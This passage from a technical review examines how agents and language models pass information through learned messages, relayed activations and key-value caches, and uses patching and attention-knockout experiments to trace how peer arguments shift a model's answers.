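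In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed agents' inputs and internal units in separate tests. Two agents on opposite sides of a barrier had to "nose-poke" within two time steps of each other to earn a shared reward. Removing the partner's location from an agent's input substantially reduced the number of successful trials, but had no such effect on agents that earned rewards independently.

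Jiang and colleagues also identified "proceed" units, which were more active when both agents were approaching their targets, and "hold" units, which were more active when an agent was close but its partner was far away. Removing the proceed units reduced the number of pokes by 73%. Removing the hold units barely changed the number of pokes but caused more of them to fail to coincide with the partner's. Removing random units had little effect, even when the researchers removed enough of them to match the variance of the selected units.

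The partner's location plausibly affects the agent's timing through these units, but the two tests don't measure how much of the effect passes through them. To find out, an experimenter could hide the partner, set the hold units' activations to their values from a run in which the partner was visible and far away, and see whether the agent waits again.

### The missing experiment

Liu changed the message but did not directly change the receiver's internal activations. Bush and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues changed internal activations, but in agents that received no messages. Here too, none of the studies changes a learned message and then copies the resulting activations from one run of the receiver into another.

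Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for applying such methods directly to trained agents, without redesigning their networks to be easier to interpret. They list activation patching as an available method and suggest that causal interventions could help decode learned communication. They also propose comparing agents' internal representations to find messages with similar meanings. They don't test these proposals, and they warn that explanations produced after training can be misleading and need better evaluation methods.

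Liu's game would be good for checking the procedure, because replacing the symbol has a large and known effect. A more informative test would give the receiver its own observation and a delay before it acts, as in the hallway with two doors. Patching could then show whether the receiver keeps the message in separate units until it chooses, or immediately combines it with its other evidence.

Such an experiment need not take much compute. DIAL's two recurrent layers have 128 units each, so patching each unit separately at every step of a ten-step episode would take 2,560 replays for each pair of messages.

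## Language models that exchange internal states, 2025 to 2026

A language model usually has to put its internal state into words before another model can use it. Several recent methods instead copy activations from the sender's network into the receiver's. This is the same operation as activation patching, but its purpose is to help the receiver with its task rather than to find out what the activation does.

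### Grafting one activation

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, grafted a single activation from one model into another:

1. Run the sender on its own prompt up to layer $k$, and save the residual stream at the last token.
2. Run the receiver on a different prompt and pause it after layer $j$.
3. At the receiver's last token, add the sender's activation to the receiver's own, average the two, or replace the receiver's activation with the sender's.
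4. Let the receiver continue from layer $j+1$ and write its answer.

In one test, the sender read a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens", and the receiver had to name the country Alice was in. Both were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, so this was ordinary activation patching between two prompts. Over 100 questions, the receiver was right 2% of the time without a message, 77% with a message in English, 83% when one activation at one token was replaced with the sender's, and 86% when it could read both prompts. Adding or averaging the two activations gave about 70%, perhaps because the receiver's later layers don't normally process anything like the result.

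Ramesh and Li set both $k$ and $j$ to 26 after trying every pair of layers from 1 to 30 on this game and one other, so the 83% may be slightly too high. They don't report a control that uses an activation from a different question, but this matters little here because the answer changes from question to question and the receiver can almost never answer correctly on its own.

The control matters much more on standard benchmarks, where both models read the same question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen-2.5-1.5B solved 20% alone and Qwen-2.5-3B solved 35%. With an activation from the smaller model, the larger one solved 70%. The smaller model is unlikely to be supplying that many answers, since it solves so few problems alone. Its activation may instead change how the larger model begins its response. In four of the seven sample answers that Ramesh and Li print (from a pair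 of Llama models), the receiver works through numbered steps, which neither model does alone on those problems. Using an activation from a different problem would test this explanation.

In *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) gave the sender a passage containing the answer to a question and gave the receiver the same passage with the answer blanked out, so that the receiver needed the message. When both were copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, overwriting the receiver's activations at the blank passed on the missing fact without any training. The experimenters had to supply the position of the blank and pick the layer from several they tried, so the result shows that the receiver can use the right activation when it is put in the right place.

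Deng and colleagues failed in every attempt to share internal states between different model families. Ramesh and Li reported gains across families, but on benchmarks that the receiver could partly solve alone. The failed attempts are a further reason to doubt that those gains came from the content of the activation, although Deng and colleagues used only one sender from another family, the fairly old GPT-Neo-1.3B.

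### Relaying the key-value cache

Other systems pass on much more than one activation. At every layer of a transformer, each token has a *key* and a *value*. An attention head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set a weight for each one, then uses those weights to average their values. Models store the keys and values in a *key-value cache* to avoid computing them again. The cache contains everything that later tokens can read from earlier ones.

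*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which agents relay this cache. In the sequential version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three takes its final-layer activation, uses a fixed matrix to convert it into a form that resembles a word embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input. It repeats this for up to 80 steps, each of which adds entries to the cache. The next agent places the whole cache in front of its own.

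The receiver keeps its own keys and values and gets extra positions to attend to. When Deng and colleagues instead replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar keys it had produced on other texts, accuracy fell to zero, compared with 18% for the blanked passage alone. Placing the sender's cache beside the receiver's own, by contrast, helped even before any training. Their explanation is that keys compete for attention, so a small change in one key can direct a head to the wrong token.

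Zou and colleagues call the relay lossless. They prove that a receiver produces the same output from the relayed cache as it would from processing the earlier agent's outputs directly. The proof concerns what information is available to the receiver, which may still ignore that information.

Probes don't establish whether the agents communicate either. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (2026) decoded the task and each agent's role almost perfectly from the hidden states of a four-agent system of this type. It could also decode whether the answer was correct, but it could do so equally well from a single agent working alone. The correctness signal therefore comes from the underlying model and is not evidence of communication.

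### Presence, content and the other agent

Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS by changing the relayed message in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They compared four settings: the original message, no message, messages for other problems, and a *self-generated message*, which the receiver produces for the same problem through the same interface and with the same amount of computation. If the self-generated message works as well as the original, the receiver didn't need a separate sender.

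They calculate five measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The message with whether the sender's own answer was correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the original message and with none |
| Causal influence of communication | The receiver's predictions with the original message and with another problem's |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the original message and with another problem's |
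| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the original message and with a self-generated one |

The first measure concerns what the message encodes, the next two whether the receiver's predictions change, and the last two whether its answers improve. If $U$ is accuracy in each setting, the message's overall effect splits into three parts:

$$U_{\text{orig}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{self}} - U_{\text{other}}) + (U_{\text{orig}} - U_{\text{self}}).$$

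The equation is exact because the intermediate terms cancel. The first part is the effect of receiving a message made for another problem. The second and third parts add up to the content-attributable gain. The third alone is the self-substitution gap, which Zhang and Emu interpret as the value of having another agent.

The table gives the results in percentage points. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions.

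| Test and model | Problems × random seeds | Overall effect | Effect of another problem's message | Content-attributable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
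| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On GSM8K, the message seems to have almost no overall effect on the 4B model because two larger effects nearly cancel. The 95% confidence intervals for both exclude zero. In the 8B model, both estimates change sign, though Zhang and Emu don't claim that either differs reliably from zero. On MATH-500, the interval for the 4B model's gain from the message's content runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points, so the gain could be very small or nearly as large as the whole effect. The 8B model's interval includes zero.

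For the 4B model on GSM8K, the three parts are −6.17, +7.17 and −2.00. The receiver's self-generated message did slightly better than the sender's, although the interval for the difference includes zero. The information about the problem was therefore useful, but there is no sign that it had to come from another agent.

For the 8B model on MATH-500, the self-substitution gap was 10.00 points, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. The receiver's own message was no better than none, while messages the sender had made for *other* problems improved accuracy by 8.13 points. Most of the gap must therefore come from something the sender's messages have in common, not from information about the specific problem that the receiver couldn't work out. The test used 40 problems and one seed, so 10 points is a difference of only four problems.

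Changes in the receiver's predictions were a poor guide to changes in accuracy. In several runs of the 4B model, the message strongly affected the first word of the answer without improving accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose even in runs where the first word's probabilities barely changed.

Zhang and Emu also define recovery for parts of a message, such as selected layers or token positions, but they report results only for whole messages.

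### A message the receiver needs

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, audited LatentMAS with more data and added a task that the receiver can't do alone. The sender reads four made-up facts, each linking one nonsense word to another. The receiver sees only a question about one of the facts, with four possible answers. Cheng and colleagues ran 500 such questions with three random seeds.

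With the original cache, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly. When the sender had read four facts irrelevant to the question, accuracy was 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing. With a cache from another question, accuracy fell below chance, to between 11% and 12%, because in 64% of cases the receiver chose the answer that was correct for that other question. The receiver was therefore using the content of the cache, even when that content was wrong for its own question. Four other models scored 58 to 79 points higher with the original cache than with irrelevant facts.

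Cheng and colleagues then turned to standard benchmarks, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They used 500 questions and five seeds for each test. Average accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Model and test | No message | Zeros | Another question's message | Original message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 95.6 | 95.8 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
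| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 64.2 | 60.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 |

The last two columns are nearly the same. In these five tests and two more with Qwen3-14B, the difference was statistically within 2.8 points of zero. Cheng and colleagues chose that margin because Zou and colleagues reported an average gain of 2.8% from LatentMAS over agents that exchange text, although that is a different comparison. On GSM8K with the 8B model, the 90% interval was within about one point of zero. In two tests with a model from another family, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the original message had no detectable advantage, but the data couldn't establish that the difference was within the 2.8-point margin.

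Cheng and colleagues' larger samples help to interpret Zhang and Emu's GSM8K results. For the 4B model, the larger samples give an overall effect of −1.6 points, with −3.1 from another problem's message and +1.5 from content. The signs match Zhang and Emu's, but both parts are smaller. For the 8B model, the content effect is 0.0, so the −2.29 that Zhang and Emu found on 60 problems was probably noise or specific to their settings.

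On MedQA, the relay improved accuracy by 11 points, but a cache from another question improved it by 10.6. Much of the gain seems to come from better answer formatting. The scoring program couldn't find an answer in 554 of 2,500 responses without a message, compared with 34 with the original cache. Among the readable responses, 82% were correct without a message and 76% with one. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since the unreadable responses may have been to harder questions, but better formatting could account for the whole gain.

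On MedQA, replacing the original message with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's message lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Testing with zeros alone would therefore have given misleadingly strong evidence of communication. For Mistral-Nemo-12B on GSM8K, zeros lowered accuracy by 78 points, again with no detectable benefit from matching the message to the problem.

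Cheng and colleagues also used the made-up facts to test whether two other systems transmit information the receiver needs. KVComm relays the cache from only some layers, 11 of 36 in this test. The receiver answered 31% to 33% of questions correctly with the original cache and 22% to 23% with another question's. C2C uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for a different model. The receiver answered about 23% correctly with the original caches and 21% to 25% with mismatched ones, so there was no sign that the facts got through. They tested each system in only one configuration, and the C2C result doesn't rule out transfer between other pairs of models.

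The LatentMAS cache contains both the sender's prompt and the "latent thoughts" the sender generated afterwards. When Cheng and colleagues used a setting that keeps only the latent thoughts, accuracy on the made-up facts fell to about 3.5%, whether the message was the original or a mismatched one. This suggests that the cached prompt had carried the facts. But only about a fifth of the responses were readable in this setting, so it also disrupted the receiver in other ways.

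### Why a wrong message can do more harm than silence

In several of these tests, the receiver did worse with a message from another example than with no message. The hallway with two doors shows how this can happen. Suppose the receiver trusts the sender more than its own hearing and always opens the door it considers more likely to be safe. Without a message, it relies on its hearing and is right 85% of the time. It is always right with a true message and always wrong with a false one, which overrides what it heard.

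If the replacement comes from a random other case, it names the safe door half the time, and accuracy is 50%. The decomposition then gives

$$100 - 85 = (50 - 85) + (100 - 50), \qquad\text{or}\qquad 15 = -35 + 50.$$

The content-attributable gain is 50 points, but the message improves accuracy by only 15. The first part of the decomposition is negative, even though merely receiving a message does not harm this receiver. The parts add up exactly to the total change in accuracy, but the first measures the effect of a message's presence only if wrong content has no effect of its own. The −6.17 points that Zhang and Emu found for the 4B model could therefore reflect disruption by the relay, misleading content, or both.

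*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* has the clearest case on natural questions. Diffusion language models start from a masked answer and revise it over several steps. During these revisions, the sender compresses its state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and a small trained network converts them into extra input for the receiver. The natural questions come from QASC, a set of eight-option science questions that each require combining two facts. The experimenters gave each agent one of the two facts.

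The accuracies given earlier (72.6% with no message, 80.8% with the right one and 46.8% with the wrong one) come from 1,000 of these questions. The overall gain of 8.2 points (95% interval 5.7 to 10.7) combines a loss of 25.8 points from receiving a wrong message instead of none with a gain of 34.0 points from content, the difference between the right and wrong messages (interval 30.7 to 37.2). The wrong messages came from questions whose correct option had a different label, and the experimenters had trained the message-writing part of the network to preserve the correct option's label. A wrong message therefore probably directed the receiver to a particular wrong option, much as the mismatched caches did in Cheng and colleagues' test.

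A wrong message can be harmless if the receiver has good enough evidence of its own. When Cheng and colleagues put the made-up facts in the receiver's prompt as text and also gave it the cache from a different question, the receiver still answered every question correctly.

The synthetic task in the diffusion study provides better evidence of what the message carries. The receiver has to follow a chain of two to four facts, some of which only the sender knows. Accuracy stayed near chance when the real message was replaced with zeros, with random numbers of the same average and spread, or with the receiver's own message. When the experimenters swapped the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases. Its answers fitted the new fact 72.9% of the time, which equals its accuracy with the original message, so it followed the substituted facts as reliably as the true ones.

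The timing of exchanges also affected accuracy. On QASC, a single exchange just before the decision gave 87.8%, 7 points more than four exchanges along the way. In another task, one agent knew which of ten codes to look up and the other had the table of codes. A single late exchange left accuracy at 10.8%, because the second agent needed the first agent's request before it could reply. Two-way exchange gave 100%.

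These results show that a language model with fixed weights can use the content of a channel that researchers have trained. They provide little evidence about whether models would develop such a channel without this supervision. On the synthetic task, training included a contrast between right and wrong messages, so the receiver's sensitivity to wrong messages comes partly from that training. The trained channel also gave no detectable benefit in initial trials on other tasks. The reinforcement-learning agents in Liu's game provide better evidence about spontaneous communication, because they learned their symbols from the game's rewards.

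### Exchanging messages with the same content

Replacing a message with one from another example changes everything about it at once, so a fall in accuracy shows that the receiver depends on some difference between the two messages, but not which difference. In *What You Can't See Is What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) addressed this by also swapping messages that should have the same content.

Four agents share one small language model, which Marincat calls their genome, and pass messages along a chain. Each message, or packet, consists of two vectors. The task is arithmetic modulo 17. The first agent gets a starting number, and the others get up to three operations described in words. Each agent can read only its own part of the problem in the *restricted* version and all the parts in the *global* version.

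Suppose the problem is to start with 5, add 3 and then double. The agent that adds should send a packet representing 8, and the final answer is 16. If the packet represents only the running value, replacing it with one from a problem that reaches 8 by doubling 4 should leave the answer at 16. Replacing it with a packet representing 9 should change the answer to 1, because doubling 9 gives 18, which is 1 modulo 17.

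Marincat tested this on six restricted groups of agents, using problems that each group had answered correctly:

| Replacement packet | Measured outcome | Restricted groups | Successful global group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same running value, from another problem | Answer stays correct | 94–100% | 12–25% |
| Different running value | Answer changes as predicted | 74–100% | 15–26% |
| Deleted or replaced with noise | Answer stays correct | At most 11% | At most 7% |

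In the restricted groups, the packets worked almost as if they contained only the running value. This is stronger evidence about content than a drop in accuracy, because that hypothesis predicts both when the answer should stay the same and what it should change to. The finding applies to the problems these groups could solve, which were 53% to 89% of those tested.

The last column shows why the extra test is useful. Only one of ten global groups learned to solve new problems well. It depended on its messages just as much, since deleting them reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Yet packets with the same running value were not interchangeable, so its messages must have depended on more than that value. One possible reason is that a packet from another problem conflicted with what the agent saw, since each agent in this group could read the entire problem.

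The comparison can't establish that restricted vision caused the simpler code, because only one successful global group was available to test, and hiding the other parts of the problem also revealed to each agent which part was its own. An additional classifier helped shape the packets during the first half of training, so the restricted code did not arise entirely without guidance.

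## Which layers and attention paths carry a text message, 2026

When agents exchange text, the message becomes part of the receiver's prompt, alongside the question and the receiver's earlier answers. Patching follows the same procedure as before, but the experimenter first has to decide which tokens in the two prompts correspond.

### Matching tokens across prompts

This is easy when "right" replaces "left", but two paragraphs of argument usually differ in length, and a prompt with no message is even shorter.

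One solution is to write prompts of equal length. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, rejected test prompts whose altered versions had a different number of tokens. This is practical for short prompts but much harder for arguments a model writes freely.

Another option is to match tokens by their role. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. An experimenter could label a peer's name, argument and answer in the same way to compare results across cases, but copying activations between two runs still requires tokens that line up within each pair. Haklay and colleagues also found that a connection in GPT-2 small could help at one token and hurt at another. Ignoring position let these effects cancel, which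 changed 17.1% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking method was applied to different samples of data.

Kumarappan and Mujoo use the simplest solution, which is to compare the runs at a token that both prompts share after the message. They end both prompts with "The correct answer is (" and copy the residual stream at the opening bracket.

However, the bracket gives only a partial view. In early layers, the receiver may have processed the message at its own tokens without passing anything to the bracket. The message also stays in the prompt during the patched run, so later layers can read it again.

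### Three peers who argue for a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 multiple-choice questions from the humanities. Without input from other models, it gave the correct answer to each question a probability above 0.8. They then added arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, followed by the statement that all three agreed. The probability of the correct answer fell by 0.764 on average.

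They copied the residual stream at the bracket from the run without messages into the run with them, one layer at a time:

| Layer copied | Rise in probability of the correct answer | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | None detectable | 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 and later | About 0.74 | 96.8% |

Copying the outputs of a layer's two parts separately showed that attention was responsible. At layer 14, the attention output raised the probability by 0.230, while the MLP output changed it by −0.017. At layer 17, the figures were 0.547 and −0.012. The MLP effect was indistinguishable from zero in every layer from 14 to 18. (Kumarappan and Mujoo also write that copying the whole stream had 5 to 10 times the effect of copying a single layer's outputs in layers 15 to 18. That can't be true of layer 17, because five times 0.547 is more than 1.)

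The MLP result covers only one MLP at a time, in five layers, at the end of the prompt. MLPs could still process the message at the message's own tokens before attention moves it. Several MLPs could also matter together even if none matters alone, as the GPT-2 XL experiments suggest.

Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same rise between layers 14 and 18 on 358 questions, and copying its state at layer 30 recovered 99.5% of the loss. Llama's pattern also held on 200 science and mathematics questions.

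These tests compare prompts with messages to prompts without them, so they don't separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving one. A smaller test on 50 questions comes closer, because both prompts contained messages. The correct answer had a probability of 0.176 when all three peers were wrong and 0.842 when one of them argued for the correct answer. Copying states from the run with the dissenter into the unanimous run raised the probability to 0.599, averaged over layers 14 to 18, which is 64% of the difference. Copying in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.595, or 37% of the difference. The states in these layers therefore depend on what the peers argue, not only on whether there are peers.

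### What recovery at a late layer shows

Restoring the activation at layer 25 recovered as much of the loss as restoring it at layer 18. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a restored activation includes the effects of every earlier layer, so this result doesn't mean that layer 25 itself processes the message.

Suppose a receiver has six layers, and a head in layer 3 copies "left" to the last token, where the remaining layers pass it on unchanged. Copying the last token's stream recovers nothing after layers 1 and 2 and everything after layers 3 to 6, although only layer 3 moved the information. Increases in recovery therefore indicate where the information moved. In Llama, the gain in recovery was 0.289 by layer 14, another 0.379 by layer 16 and about 0.07 more by layer 18.

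The plateau shows that the later layers hardly brought the wrong answer back once the bracket had the state from the run without messages, even though they could still attend to the peers' arguments. The null result at layers 10 to 12 is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the bracket's state there made no difference to the answer. Attention had possibly not yet moved the message to the bracket, and the message could already have changed activations at other tokens.

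*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found such earlier changes. The study compared prompts containing a passage that argued for a wrong answer with prompts containing a neutral sentence. In its Llama-3 model, most of the passage's effect passed through one attention head in layer 17, which copies whichever answer option it attends to. Restoring only this head's attention pattern raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 points, compared with 47.3 points for restoring its whole output.

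Heads in earlier layers attended to keywords in the passage and changed the activations at the answer options, which shifted a later head's attention to a different option. When Sun and colleagues held the later head's attention fixed, changes to the earlier layers had much less effect on the answer.

Layer 17 also stood out in Kumarappan and Mujoo's test, but the message can't have taken quite the same route. Sun and colleagues put the passage before the answer options, so the options' tokens could attend to it. Kumarappan and Mujoo put the options first, so the peer arguments must have reached the bracket without changing the representations of the original options.

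### Base models and suppressed features

A common explanation for why models give in to their peers is that training on human feedback rewards agreement. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this by comparing instruction-tuned models with their base models, which have learned only to predict text. They counted a model as giving in when its state at layer 25 was closer to its typical state for the wrong answer than for the correct one.

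The study compared base and tuned models from four families, presenting the messages in three ways and using questions that both versions answered confidently. The base model gave in at least as often as the tuned model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In Qwen2.5-7B, when the prompt presented the peers' arguments as the model's own earlier turns, the base model gave in 92.0% of the time and the tuned model 37.9%. Feedback training is therefore not necessary for the effect and often reduces it. It is less certain whether the same components are responsible in both versions. The wrong answer overtakes the correct one at similar layers in both, but this part of the study doesn't use patching.

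Kumarappan and Mujoo also asked whether the messages activate a separate mechanism for agreeing or weaken the features that the model normally uses. They split the stream at layer 19 into many features, took the 100 that the messages changed most, and reset each to its average value without messages. On 50 questions, this lowered the probability of the peers' answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features that the messages weakened lowered it by 15.6 points, and resetting only those they strengthened lowered it by 2.3. They conclude that the messages mainly suppress existing features.

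This is reasonable evidence about why the wrong answer gains probability, but not about why the correct one loses it. Resetting all 100 features raised the correct answer's probability by only 3.5 points, while copying the whole stream at about the same depth restored roughly 74 points. Most of the lost probability went to the two remaining wrong answers. A second test subtracted the average difference between the two kinds of run from the stream at layer 25, which raised the correct answer's probability by 10.5 points. This test can't distinguish suppression from activation, because the subtraction both removes what the messages added and restores what they removed.

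### Separating a peer's influence from a second attempt

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses might have changed it anyway when asked again. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this in debates between three copies of the same model. In the *reflection* condition, each agent gets the same question and its own previous response for the same number of rounds, but not the other agents' responses.

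They stopped agents before they had written any new reasoning and forced them to answer at once. Among responses that went on to change the agent's answer, this early answer often matched the eventual one:

| Model | After reading peers | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So the receiver's state already reflects much of the peers' influence before the receiver starts writing. Batra and colleagues measure that influence at a *decision token*, an opening bracket like the one Kumarappan and Mujoo use. But a third to a half of the changes after debate were not yet visible at that token, and neither study's internal tests cover what happens while the receiver writes.

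To find out which part of a message matters, Batra and colleagues showed the receiver either only the peers' final answers or their responses without the final-answer line. The decision score was the log probability of the peer's answer minus that of the receiver's previous answer. In Qwen, the answers alone raised the score by 0.59 logits compared with no messages, the reasoning alone by 1.31, and the full messages by 1.95. The reasoning alone therefore multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's answer by 3.7, and the answers alone by 1.8. However, reasoning can reveal its conclusion even without the last line, so the 1.31 probably includes some of the answer's effect.

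The two parts added up almost exactly in Qwen, but their sum was 0.69 logits too small in Llama and 0.43 logits too large in Gemma.

A message can have more influence if it states that its arguments agree. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, the receiving agent adopted the arguments' answer on 35.75% of questions after reading three unattributed arguments, and on 81% when a closing line added that all three agreed on the answer.

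The label on a message also matters. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the receiver's own, without changing its wording, the score moved towards that response by 0.75 to 1.30 logits, depending on the model. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the score by at most 0.03. This fits Kumarappan and Mujoo's finding that Llama gave in on 97.75% of questions when the arguments appeared as its own earlier turns, compared with 75.75% when they appeared in a user's message.

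### Blocking attention to a message

Patching replaces a component's output, whereas *attention knockout* stops one token from attending to another. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to 2023 work on transformers by Geva and colleagues. The experimenter sets the second token's score to minus infinity before the attention head turns its scores into weights. That token's weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one.

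Batra and colleagues blocked the disagreeing peers' messages in every attention layer, for every token after the messages. They compared the result with a prompt in which neutral filler of the same length replaced those messages:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{D_{\text{message}} - D_{\text{blocked}}}{D_{\text{message}} - D_{\text{filler}}}.$$

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
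| Layers that accept a block | 8 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 42 of 42 |
| Share of the message's effect removed | 80% | 132% | 117% |
| 95% interval | 75–84% | 122–144% | 111–123% |

A share above 100% means that blocking the message moved the score further than replacing it with filler did. For example, if the score is 1 with the message, −2 with filler and −3 with the message blocked, the share is 4/3, or 133%.

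This could happen because blocking a message increases the other attention weights. Suppose a head puts 50% of its weight on the peer's message, 30% on the receiver's own previous answer and 20% on the question. Blocking the message raises the other two weights to 60% and 40%, which doubles the weight on the receiver's previous answer. Filler, unlike a blocked message, still takes up some of the attention. Consistent with this, blocking part of the receiver's own earlier response instead of the message made the peers' measured effect 14% larger in Qwen and 20% larger in Gemma.

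Batra and colleagues interpret the shares above 100% as "all of the effect". That is sensible for Llama and Gemma, where tokens exchange information only through attention. But if blocking has the same side effect in Qwen, the 80% figure is too high, and more than 20% of the message's effect may bypass attention in that model.

Batra and colleagues also stopped only the decision token from attending to the messages. This removed roughly 20% to 30% of the effect, even when they did it in every attention layer. They infer that tokens between the messages and the decision token read most of the content and pass it on. The result shows that the decision token can get the content indirectly. But if the direct and indirect routes can each carry most of the effect alone, blocking either one will remove little of it, as with the receiver that needed only one of its two units. Blocking attention to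 the messages only from the tokens in between would help settle this. They did so just for the few tokens of the answer prefix, which removed 9% or less of the effect.

### The route a mask cannot block

Qwen3.5-9B is a *hybrid* model. Every fourth layer uses ordinary attention, and the other 24 are recurrent. Like the recurrent receivers described earlier, a recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each token, rather than assigning separate weights to earlier tokens. The state combines the message with everything else, so the message has no separate entry that an attention mask could set to zero.

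Zeng and colleagues showed that this state can direct the same model's answers. They gave it a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one word's partner. Then they took two prompts with the same list but different questions and, just before the last token, copied the recurrent state of layers 16 to 18 from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. The copied state determined which pair the next attention layer looked up. Copying the states of two earlier groups of recurrent layers had no effect.

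This shows that the route exists and can be decisive, but a question about one word is much simpler than a peer's argument, so it doesn't show how much of an argument the route carries. In Qwen, tokens exchange information only through attention and the recurrent layers, so whatever still gets through when attention is blocked probably travels through the recurrent layers.

Researchers can also cut recurrent connections, though less cleanly. Endy and colleagues worked with Mamba, a family of recurrent language models in which one can calculate how much each earlier token contributes to a later one and set that contribution to zero. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that each layer of the model it studied first mixes a token into the next three positions, so cutting the connection from one token leaves copies of its information in those positions.

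For Qwen, copying the recurrent state might be easier than cutting it. Batra and colleagues' filler has the same number of tokens as the message it replaces, so an experimenter could copy the recurrent states from the end of the filler to the end of the message while blocking attention. If this removed the message's entire effect, repeating the test layer by layer would show which recurrent layers had carried it.

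Batra and colleagues ran a second test, *residual interchange*, that doesn't rely on blocking. They described a peer as having either a strong or a poor track record, in phrases with the same number of tokens, and copied the residual stream at those tokens from one run into the other. At layer 12, this recovered 24% of the difference in Qwen and 3% in Llama, and at the same relative depth it recovered 6% in Gemma. The residual stream at those tokens therefore continued to matter until a later layer in Qwen than in Llama or Gemma.

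They treat this as independent support for a recurrent route, but sparse attention could explain it equally well. By layer 12, the description has passed through only three attention layers in Qwen and about twelve in Llama, so attention has had fewer chances to carry it to later tokens in Qwen. The test also concerns a description of the peer, not the peer's argument.

### Do the two studies agree about attention?

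Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that attention carries the peers' influence. Part of that conclusion follows from this model's architecture. A complete block had to remove the whole effect, so the 132% is mainly a check that the block works. Kumarappan and Mujoo's more informative finding is that the influence reaches the end of the prompt between layers 14 and 18, with no detectable contribution from the MLPs there.

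They found nearly the whole effect at the last token, while Batra and colleagues found that blocking that token's direct attention to the messages removed less than a third of the effect. The two results are compatible because copying the last token's state replaces everything it has gathered, whether directly from the messages or through other tokens, while blocking cuts only the direct route.

The disagreement is about how far the conclusion extends. Batra and colleagues argue that tracing attention alone underestimates a peer's influence in hybrid models, although they tested only one such model and two others for comparison. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested no hybrid models, but their main method would still work in one, because the residual stream at the last token also contains whatever the recurrent layers have added. Only their second step, which divides the effect between attention and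 MLPs, would need a third category for the recurrent layers.

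## Whether restored activations reproduce a message's effect, 2026

Kumarappan and Mujoo undid almost all of a message's effect by copying activations from a run without the message. This does not show that the activations had to come from that particular run. If the activations they replaced were pushing the receiver towards a wrong answer, nearly any replacement might have helped.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a case like this in the name task, where the correct answer is "Mary". Early in training, the small language model Pythia-160M preferred "John" by 0.753 logits. Replacing the activations at the second "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there moved the score 0.953 towards "Mary". Random vectors of the same length moved it 0.920, so almost all of the effect came from removing the old activations rather than from the new ones.

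The equivalent control for messages is to copy activations from a run with a different message. If those activations restore the answer equally well, the effect doesn't depend on the original message's content.

### Activations from another message

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers*, ran this control on language models that exchange text. (This is a different group from the Meng and colleagues who studied GPT-2 XL.) In the reference run, they leave out the message or shuffle its tokens. In the replacement run, they restore activations from the original run at six layers, but only at tokens that come after the message and appear in every run.

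They define recovery over many cases as a ratio of averages:

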